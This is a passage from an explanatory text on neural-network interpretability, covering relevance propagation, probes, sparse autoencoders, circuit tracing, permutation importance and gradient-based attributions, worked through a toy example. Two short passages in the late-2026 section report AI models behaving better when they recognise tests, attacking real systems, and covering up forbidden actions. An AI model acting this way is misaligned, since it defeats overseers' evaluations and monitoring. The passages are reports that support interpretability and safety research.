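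Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The calculation continues layer by layer until it reaches the input features. LRP needs only one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than covering up parts of an image one by one. But when the contributions to a sum nearly cancel, the denominator is close to 0 and the shares become very large. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently, and these choices change the heatmap.

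In network B at our x, the unit that squares X1 − X2 contributes −3 to the output. Before squaring, its sum is 1 − (−1) = 2, and X1 and X2 each supply half of it, so each gets −1.5. The other squaring unit outputs 0, so it passes on no relevance. X3 gets 1 and X4 gets 4, so the result matches the marginal Shapley values.

Network A needs an additional rule because it multiplies two features, and the formula covers only weighted sums. Networks that process text often contain such multiplications, in which one number, the gate, controls how much of another, the signal, gets through. A common rule gives all the relevance to the signal. If we treat X2 as the gate, X1 gets −3 and X2 gets 0, although changing X2 from −1 to +1 would raise the prediction by 6. Although LRP has used more information about network A than a model-agnostic method could, a reader who takes the 0 to mean that X2 was irrelevant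 will be misled.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer of a language model carries information about whether a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher records the layer's activations a for many sentences, labels each sentence, and fits

p = σ(w·a + b)

where p is the estimated probability of the past tense, w and b are the probe's parameters, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new sentences shows that a simple formula can extract the tense from that layer.

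Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. In network B, for example, the two squares add up to 2·X1² + 2·X2², which equals 2·X1² + 2 because X2 is always +1 or −1. A linear probe on these two units can therefore recover X1² perfectly, but the output depends only on the difference between the squares, so X1² plays no part in the prediction. The same probe would fail in network A, where the product unit has no linear relationship with X1². To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes.

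A successful probe may not even show that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which probes, attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against serious alternatives. A random network is a useful comparison for any internal method, because if the method produces an equally good explanation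 of the random network, its explanation of the trained one is poor evidence about the effects of training.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe can find only concepts the researcher chose in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained to find concepts without using labels. Their main motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated concepts and be hard to interpret.

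A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the original one. It converts an activation vector a into a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild a from h:

h = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = V·h + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and W, V, b and c are parameters. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σhₖ, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many large entries in h. With a suitable λ, only a few entries are above 0 for any one piece of text. Researchers collect the texts that most strongly activate each entry and give the entry a label, such as "sport". They usually call the entries features, but calling them latents avoids confusion with input features.

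*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had extracted latents from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It lists known problems, including latents that never activate, duplicates, single concepts that split into several latents, and different results from different random starting points. Reconstruction is also imperfect. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The estimate is old and rests on extrapolation, but it shows why a reconstruction error that looks small can matter. The autoencoder may leave out the information a researcher needs.

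Latents describe what a layer represents at one moment. Circuit tracing tries to show how they combine to produce an answer. One way to do it uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they can stand in for the layer itself. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Train transcoders to replace the layers that are hardest to interpret.
2. Run the model on one prompt, record the active latents, and add correction terms for whatever the transcoders get wrong.
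3. Hold fixed the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words. The direct effect of one latent on another is then its activation multiplied by a connecting weight.
4. Drop the weak connections, which leaves a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the latents in the original model and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts.

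Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One layer may contain a latent for the player and another a latent for sport, and together they may activate a latent for a discussion of basketball. A probe could find each of these concepts, but would not show that the first two produce the third.

The diagram explains one prompt, so it is a local explanation despite the amount of access it requires. It also describes a replacement model, so the last step is needed to show that the original works the same way. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, objects to this approach because researchers end up studying the replacement and usually ignore the original. Cammarata would instead study the network's own neurons and connections.

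### When the internal steps matter

Model-agnostic methods give networks A and B the same explanation, which is an advantage for many purposes. Suppose one lender uses A and another uses B. An applicant would get the same decision from both, and any change that won approval from one would win it from the other. It would be strange if one lender told the applicant that X2 had counted for nothing and the other said it had counted as much as X1. Model-agnostic methods also let a hospital compare a decision tree with a neural network before buying either, and repeat the same audit when the supplier replaces the model.

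A model-agnostic method can be applied to any model, but its explanation of one model does not necessarily hold for another. Sawant and Krejčí note that, because of the Rashomon effect, LIME and SHAP can rank features very differently for two classifiers of similar accuracy.

An engineer who wants to modify a network needs to know its internal steps. Disabling the product unit in network A removes the interaction between X1 and X2 and changes nothing else. Disabling the unit that squares X1 − X2 in network B leaves ¾·(X1 + X2)², which still contains half of the interaction and adds a new effect of X1². The engineer could not predict this difference by testing the intact networks.

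Internal access can also help when the tests leave out inputs that matter. We know that networks A and B agree everywhere because we have their formulas, but a tester usually knows only that two models agree on the inputs tried so far. Suppose a network C replaces network A's term 3·X1·X2 with 3·X1 if X2 is above 0 and −3·X1 otherwise. The two networks match on all the data, where X2 is always +1 or −1. But at X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.5, the term is 3 in network C and 1.5 in network A. A single query at that point would reveal the difference, but nobody can query a language model on every possible text.

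*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, which they could not have learned from the model's ordinary outputs on those tests.

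Internal explanations, too, may not carry over from one network to another. Much of the research relies on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí warn that if it is false, each network could have its own procedure for the same task, and researchers would have to analyze each one from scratch. Networks A and B prove that different procedures are possible, but they don't show how often training produces them.

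### Objections to the classification

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten published schemes for classifying interpretation methods and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one scheme, and four of them received conflicting classifications. LIME, for instance, is classified as local in most of the schemes but as both local and global in one.

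There are two objections to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. The first is that the distinction may not be stable. New kinds of model keep appearing, so a method that works on every known model may later turn out to be model-specific. The second is that it overlaps with the distinction between post-hoc methods and models that are interpretable by design. A model-agnostic method has to be post-hoc, because building an explanation into a model requires control over how the model is made.

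Søgaard instead classifies methods along two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is backward if it passes gradients or relevance back through the network, and forward otherwise. Gradients and LRP are therefore local and backward, while probes are global and forward.

Defining model-agnostic and model-specific methods by the access they need answers the objection that the distinction is unstable. LIME needs a model's outputs and LRP needs its weights and activations. New models will not change these requirements, though gradient methods will not work on a model that lacks gradients. All model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, but so are some model-specific ones, such as LRP, probes and circuit tracing. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the post-hoc label alone whether a method will work on a model available only through a supplier's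 interface.

Søgaard's alternative has difficulties too. He argues that only global methods can be unfaithful, because local methods just read off quantities that the network computes. Yet he classifies LIME as local, and in the running example its linear formula was slightly wrong even at the input it explained. His scheme also puts gradients and LRP in the same category, although networks A and B always have the same gradients and can have different LRP results. His criticism of the published schemes is still fair. A label such as "model-specific" covers everything from the coefficient of a straight line to a circuit diagram, so it is more informative to state exactly what access a method needs and whether its results could differ between two models with identical outputs.

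### Internal methods in late 2026

Barez and colleagues' survey centres on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The gap matters because training a model to behave well and testing it with hostile prompts may not catch a model that hides its aims. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current internal methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

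Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for tools for examining models' internals had become more pressing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious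 reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress.

Some newer tools translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The text corresponds to the list h in a sparse autoencoder, except that a person can read it directly. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

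Another tool, the Jacobian lens, averages derivatives over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer. Researchers use this map to read out the concepts the layer represents. Some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

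Cammarata is more hopeful about complete explanation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counted positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. If the estimate holds up, researchers may often not need a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Even in network B, each of the two squaring units has a simple description, but neither computes the product alone.

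## Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values across cases reduces a model's accuracy. Partial dependence and Shapley values, as described above, instead explain a model's predictions whether they are right or wrong. Breiman devised permutation importance for random forests, but it works with any model.

### The calculation

1. Run the model on a set of cases with known answers and record its average loss.
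2. Shuffle one feature's column at random, leaving the other columns and the answers in place. Most cases now have a value that belongs to another case.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases, without retraining it, and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the loss in step 1 from the loss in step 3.
5. Restore the column and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next feature.

As a formula, the importance of feature j is

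PIⱼ = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct answer for case i, and xᵢ′ is case i with its shuffled value of feature j. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. The ratio can also fall below 1, for example if a model treats a feature as raising the outcome when it actually lowers it. Random values then do less harm than the true ones.

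In the running example, the loss before shuffling is 1, all of it from the noise ε. Shuffling does not change the noise, so the rise in squared error is the average squared change in the prediction. Two independent draws from a distribution with variance V have an average squared difference of 2V, which is enough to work out every score:

| Feature | Change in the prediction | Importance |
|---|---|---|
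| X1 | 3·X2·(X1′ − X1) | 9 · 1 · 2 = 18 |
| X2 | 3·X1·(X2′ − X2) | 9 · 1 · 2 = 18 |
| X3 | X3′ − X3 | 1 · 2 = 2 |
| X4 | 2·(X4′ − X4) | 4 · 4 = 16 |

The 4 in the last row comes from the variance of X4, which is 2 because X4 varies around X3 with variance 1 and X3 has variance 1.

Squaring prevents the cancellation that flattened X1's partial dependence curve, but the score does not show the direction of the effect. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a perfect model under squared error, these scores equal twice a variance-based sensitivity measure.

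### Repeats, error bars and held-out data

Each shuffle gives a slightly different score, so analysts shuffle many times and take the average. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) uses 50 repetitions in its worked example.

Repeated shuffles remove only one source of uncertainty. The score also depends on which cases are in the test set. If the question is about a learning algorithm and not one finished model, it depends on the training data too. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, describe how to measure that variation: split the data many times, train a new model on each split, and compute the scores each time. Because the splits share many cases, the usual error bars are too narrow. A common correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, replaces the usual variance of an average over k splits, s²/k, with

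s² · (1/k + n_test/n_train)

With 15 splits that each hold out a third of the data, the corrected error bars are about 2.9 times as wide as the uncorrected ones. According to Burk and colleagues, even the corrected bars sometimes cover the true value less often than they should.

The choice between training data and held-out data can change the result completely. Suppose a data set contains a column of random numbers, and a flexible model has used it to memorise the training answers. Shuffling the column in the training data breaks the memorised match and raises the loss, so the column looks important. Shuffling it in held-out data makes little difference, because the column never helped the model predict new cases. Importance computed on training data therefore reflects what the model used to fit the answers, even if it doesn't help with prediction, which is what held-out data measure. Breiman's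 original version tests each tree only on cases left out of that tree's training.

### Shuffling several features

An analyst can shuffle a group of features together, so that each case receives all their values from the same other case. For X3 and X4, the joint score is 26, more than the 18 their separate scores add up to. The two features usually rise and fall together, so when both are replaced, the two changes tend to push the prediction in the same direction. For X1 and X2, the joint score is 18, half the sum of their separate scores, because shuffling either one alone destroys the whole term 3·X1·X2.

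Another option is to shuffle features one after another. The analyst shuffles the most important feature, leaves it shuffled, and looks for the feature that now adds the most loss when shuffled. X1 and X2 tie for first in the running example, so suppose the analyst starts with X1. X4 comes next and adds 16. X3 then adds 6, more than the 2 it added when shuffled alone, and X2 adds nothing. The final order of X1, X4, X3, X2 would be a poor guide to which features to keep, because dropping X2 would make X1 useless as well.

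### Extrapolation

Shuffling X4 separately from X3 creates unlikely pairs. X4 is more than three standard deviations from its mean given X3 in 0.3% of cases in the real data, and in about 8% after shuffling. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Querying a model on combinations of feature values that the data do not contain is called extrapolation.

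The scores of 2 and 16 are still accurate, because the running example's formula holds for every pair of X3 and X4 values. But suppose a trained model follows the formula except that it predicts 10 too high whenever X4 is more than three standard deviations from its mean for the given X3. This affects only about one real case in 370 and raises the model's average squared error from 1 to just 1.27. However, the permutation importance of X3 rises from 2 to 9.8, and that of X4 from 16 to 23.8. Most of X3's score now reflects a fault that users would almost never encounter.

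Hooker and colleagues tested whether trained models have this problem, using simulated data with a known formula. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version all the features were independent, and in another the first two had a correlation of 0.9. They simulated 2,000 cases, repeated this 50 times, and trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on each data set. They then ranked the features by permutation importance.

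With independent features, all three types of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With correlated features, the linear regressions kept this order, but the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Shuffling the correlated features in the true formula would not have raised their importance scores, so the extra importance came from the trained models.

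Hooker and colleagues varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples removed the error for weakly correlated features, but strongly correlated features still ranked too high, even with 5,000 cases.

A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome depended on one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. When both features are low in a case, shuffling can give the irrelevant one a high value. No training case looks like this, but every tree has a leaf that covers the combination. In some trees, that leaf also holds training cases where both features are high, so the tree predicts a high outcome. The prediction jumps even though the shuffled feature has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on this kind of data differed much more from one another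 in regions without data than in regions with data.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and found that shuffling inflated the correlated pair's importance in random forests but hardly at all in neural networks. The networks' squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, while the forests' was 0.12. The networks had probably learned something very close to the true linear formula, which extrapolates correctly.

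On a data set of Boston house prices, the forest was much less affected, and the worst distortion occurred in a linear regression with interaction terms. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84, so the shuffled model did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. Shapley values for the same regression also relied on absurd predictions. To explain a predicted price of 6 (in thousands of dollars), the calculation used a prediction of about −1,000. An analyst therefore cannot judge from the type of model alone whether shuffling is safe.

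### Redrawing a feature to fit the others

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, which gives each case a new value of the feature that is plausible given its other features. One way to do this is to shuffle the feature only among cases whose other features are similar. In the running example, we can shuffle X4 separately among the cases with X3 = +1 and those with X3 = −1. The variance of X4 is 1 within each group, compared with 2 across all cases, so its importance falls from 16 to 8.

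The new value of X3 must be consistent with X4. When X4 is 2, X3 is almost certain to be +1, so redrawing it rarely changes anything. When X4 is 0, both values are equally likely. The variance of X3 given X4 averages about 0.45, which gives an importance of about 0.9. X1 and X2 are independent of the other features and keep their scores of 18.

The faulty model that sometimes returned a value 10 too high also gets conditional scores of 0.9 and 8. Redrawn cases follow the same distribution as real ones, so they are no more likely than real cases to fall in the region where the model goes wrong.

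### Retraining without the feature

A more direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it, train a new model on the rest, and see how much the loss rises. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Without X4, the best possible model for the running example is 3·X1·X2 + 3·X3. The coefficient of X3 rises from 1 to 3 because X3 now also stands in for X4. The new model misses only the part of 2·X4 that X3 cannot predict, which has a variance of 4.

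| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain permutation | 18 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Conditional permutation | 18 | 18 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Retraining without the feature | 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 4 |

Under squared error with ideal models, retraining without a feature always gives half the score that conditional permutation gives. A retrained model in effect replaces the missing value with its best guess. Conditional permutation replaces it with a random draw, which varies around the best guess as much as the true value does and so doubles the squared error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) removes the difference by defining importance as half the conditional score.

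Retraining avoids extrapolation because it never runs a model on altered cases. However, it requires a new model for each feature, or several per feature if training involves randomness. An auditor also cannot use it to learn how much the original model relies on X4, because it compares that model with a new one that uses X3 differently.

Hooker and colleagues also tried shuffling a feature and then retraining the model, which keeps the number of features the same. They compared this with ordinary permutation importance in a random forest, using real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low after retraining. An analyst who kept only the top features by ordinary shuffling might have chosen temperature instead of the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

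Shuffling and retraining can mislead too. In another simulation, the researchers added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but gave no further information about the outcome. They tested whether the added features improved predictions, using a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time. When they shuffled the noise features and retrained, the false positive rate was often well above 5%, especially when there were many of them. When they redrew the features conditionally and retrained, the rate stayed close to 5%. They regard this combination as the best available measure of importance.

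### Reliance and added information

Plain and conditional permutation would give different scores even if extrapolation caused no errors. In the running example, the formula is exactly right everywhere, yet X4 scores 16 by plain permutation and 8 by conditional permutation. Plain permutation measures how much the model relies on X4, while conditional permutation measures how much the model benefits from the information in X4 that the other features do not provide.

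Plain and conditional permutation differ most for near-duplicate features. Suppose a model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but uses only the Celsius column. Plain permutation gives Celsius a high score and Fahrenheit 0. Conditional permutation gives both 0, because either column can be worked out from the other. The plain score is the one needed to predict what happens if the Celsius sensor fails, and the conditional score is the one needed to decide whether the Celsius column is worth collecting. But neither column's conditional score shows that removing both could make the model's predictions much worse.

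This difference affects how to read the experiments. Borgonovo and colleagues use the conditional score as the true value in their simulation. For each of the two correlated features, this score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Plain permutation of a well-fitted linear regression still gives about 0.167, which by their standard is about five times the true value. But that regression extrapolates correctly, and 0.167 is the right measure of its reliance on the feature. The forest's further increase above 0.167, however, comes from faulty predictions.

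A gap between the plain and conditional scores therefore does not prove that extrapolation has distorted the plain one. *TRIP* (2025) offers a separate statistical test for that distortion. For an explanation method that also has to replace missing features, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both marginal and conditional results when features are strongly correlated.

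A scientist has more reason to prefer the conditional score. Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which the outcome depended on one feature but not on a second, which had a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Plain permutation gave the second feature a score of 0.15, while its conditional score was 0.004, too small to distinguish from 0. The forest may have used the second feature as a partial substitute for the first, so 0.15 may describe the forest correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the outcome depends on the second feature. In genetics, though, high scores for correlated features can be useful. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that a cluster of correlated markers may help researchers locate the variant that matters.

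### The cost of a conditional score

In the running example we know how X3 and X4 are related. With real data, an analyst has to estimate how each feature depends on all the others, which usually means fitting another model for each feature. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) argues that estimating these relationships is often easier than retraining, because features tend to have simpler relationships with one another than with the outcome.

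A common procedure predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions. This works perfectly for X4, because its errors around X3 have the same distribution in every case. For X3 it produces values such as 0.4, although the real X3 is always +1 or −1. Burk and colleagues' software offers several alternatives. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which is fast but unsuitable for categories. Another uses a special kind of random forest, which handles categories but takes more time and memory.

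The choice of method for redrawing a feature can greatly change its measured importance. Borgonovo and colleagues used two methods to redraw the zoning feature in the house-price regression, both after converting the features to a normal scale. The feature's importance fell from 220 to 0.72 with one method and to 54 with the other. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

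## Sensitivity: derivatives and shares of variance

Permutation importance measures error, so it needs cases with known answers. A sensitivity measure needs only the model and its inputs, because it describes how the output responds to a feature, whether or not the output is right. In work on neural networks, "sensitivity" usually means a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. In engineering and statistics, it more often means a share of variance, the part of the output's variation across a population that one feature accounts for. The two measures can rank features very differently. In the running example, X1 has a steeper slope than X3 or X4 at every input, but one common measure attributes 0% of the variance to it.

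### The gradient at one input

The gradient is the list of a model's derivatives with respect to each feature. For the running example it is

∂f/∂x = (3·X2, 3·X1, 1, 2)

At x = (1, −1, 1, 2) this equals (−3, 3, 1, 2), which are also the slopes of the ICE curves. Simonyan and colleagues plot such derivatives for each pixel as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change. It does not show how much X4 = 2 contributed to the prediction. In a linear model, a natural measure of that contribution is the coefficient times the feature's value. Gradient times input extends this rule to any differentiable model:

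xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At our x the result is (−3, −3, 1, 4). The numbers add up to −1, although the prediction is 2, because X1 and X2 each get the full −3 from the term they share.

Multiplying by the input also makes the result depend on how the data are coded. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) describes a related problem with shifted inputs. If we record X3 as 0 or 2 instead of −1 or +1, and subtract 1 in the formula to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but the attribution for a case originally coded +1 doubles from 1 to 2.

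### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be 0 even for a feature that produced the whole prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. When the feature is 2, the derivative is 0, and so is gradient times input, yet setting the feature to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

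Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. In the saturated model, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average derivative is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, the model's full output.

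For the running example with a baseline of zero, the path consists of the points (α, −α, α, 2α). The derivative for X1 is −3α, which averages −1.5, and X1 moves by 1. The derivative for X2 is 3α, which averages 1.5, and X2 moves by −1, so both features receive −1.5. The slopes for X3 and X4 are constant, so these features receive 1 and 4. The sum is 2, the difference between the predictions at x and at the baseline. Integrated gradients always sum to this difference, a property called completeness.

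Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. With 20 equally spaced points, the last at x, X1 and X2 each receive −1.575. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the right total and using more steps if they do not.

Integrated gradients equal the Shapley values in the running example, but the two methods often disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients give it the full output of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path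 that always treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, also meet their conditions. They also acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients can reveal faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which meant the network could not distinguish atoms that had the same type and the same number of each kind of bond.

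### The choice of baseline

The zero baseline cannot occur in the running example because X2 and X3 are never 0. Suppose we instead use the baseline (0, 1, 1, 1), where the prediction is 3. X3 then stays constant along the path, while X2 goes from 1 to −1, so the slope for X1 averages 0.

| Attribution at x = (1, −1, 1, 2) | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
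| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The last row adds up to −1, the difference between 2 and 3. Both sets of integrated gradients are correct, but they compare x with different baselines. Someone who wants to know why one loan applicant scored lower than another should use the higher-scoring applicant as the baseline.

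Images and texts have no such obvious comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near 0, such as a black image. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the original image always receives an attribution of 0, so the problem of the black ball remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists alternatives, including the population average, a blurred copy of the image, and random cases from the training data. With random cases, the analyst averages the attributions over many baselines, which gives (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4) again in the running example.

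### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps made from plain gradients often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the speckling comes from derivatives that vary sharply with tiny changes in the input. As they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see, the classifier still labelled it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

We can reproduce this by adding a ripple, 0.1·sin(100·X1), to the running example. The ripple never changes the prediction by more than 0.1, but it adds 10·cos(100·X1) to the slope for X1. At our x, the slope is now about 5.6 instead of −3, and it becomes −10.8 if X1 rises from 1 to 1.03.

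SmoothGrad averages the gradients of n copies of the input, each with random noise added:

(1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂x(x + noise)

In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 brings the average slope for X1 back to −3, but a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves it at about 2.2. An average over 50 copies with the larger noise is typically off by about 1. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest image maps when the noise was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

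They judged the maps by eye because nobody knew what a correct map would look like, and they acknowledged that the speckles might accurately describe the network. In the ripple example, each slope is correct for a different purpose. The slope of 5.6 predicts the effect of changing X1 by 0.001, while −3 is a much better guide to the effect of changing it by 0.5. Smoothing also cannot repair other faults of the method it averages. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* shows that a smoothed version of gradient times input still changes when someone merely shifts the inputs.

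### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

A saliency map that looks sensible may have little to do with the model. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any classifier, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, they reported that explanations for networks with random weights were similar to those for trained networks.

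Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that this result, for integrated gradients, came from how Adebayo's group analyzed the attributions. The test images were handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, those pixels receive an attribution of 0 in every network, and two lists that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever the other numbers are. Adebayo's group had also ignored the signs of the attributions. When the signs were included, the correlation between the trained and random networks fell to 0.

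The group's fuller paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), reported results with and without signs. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

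Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Results for gradient times input and integrated gradients were mixed. The signs in their maps were scrambled almost immediately, but a person could still make out a bird when the network was largely random, partly because both methods multiply by the input photograph. A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

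Other researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubted that these tests could identify methods whose explanations don't. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit, so an accurate method could give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one task, each image joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one by highlighting only that photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

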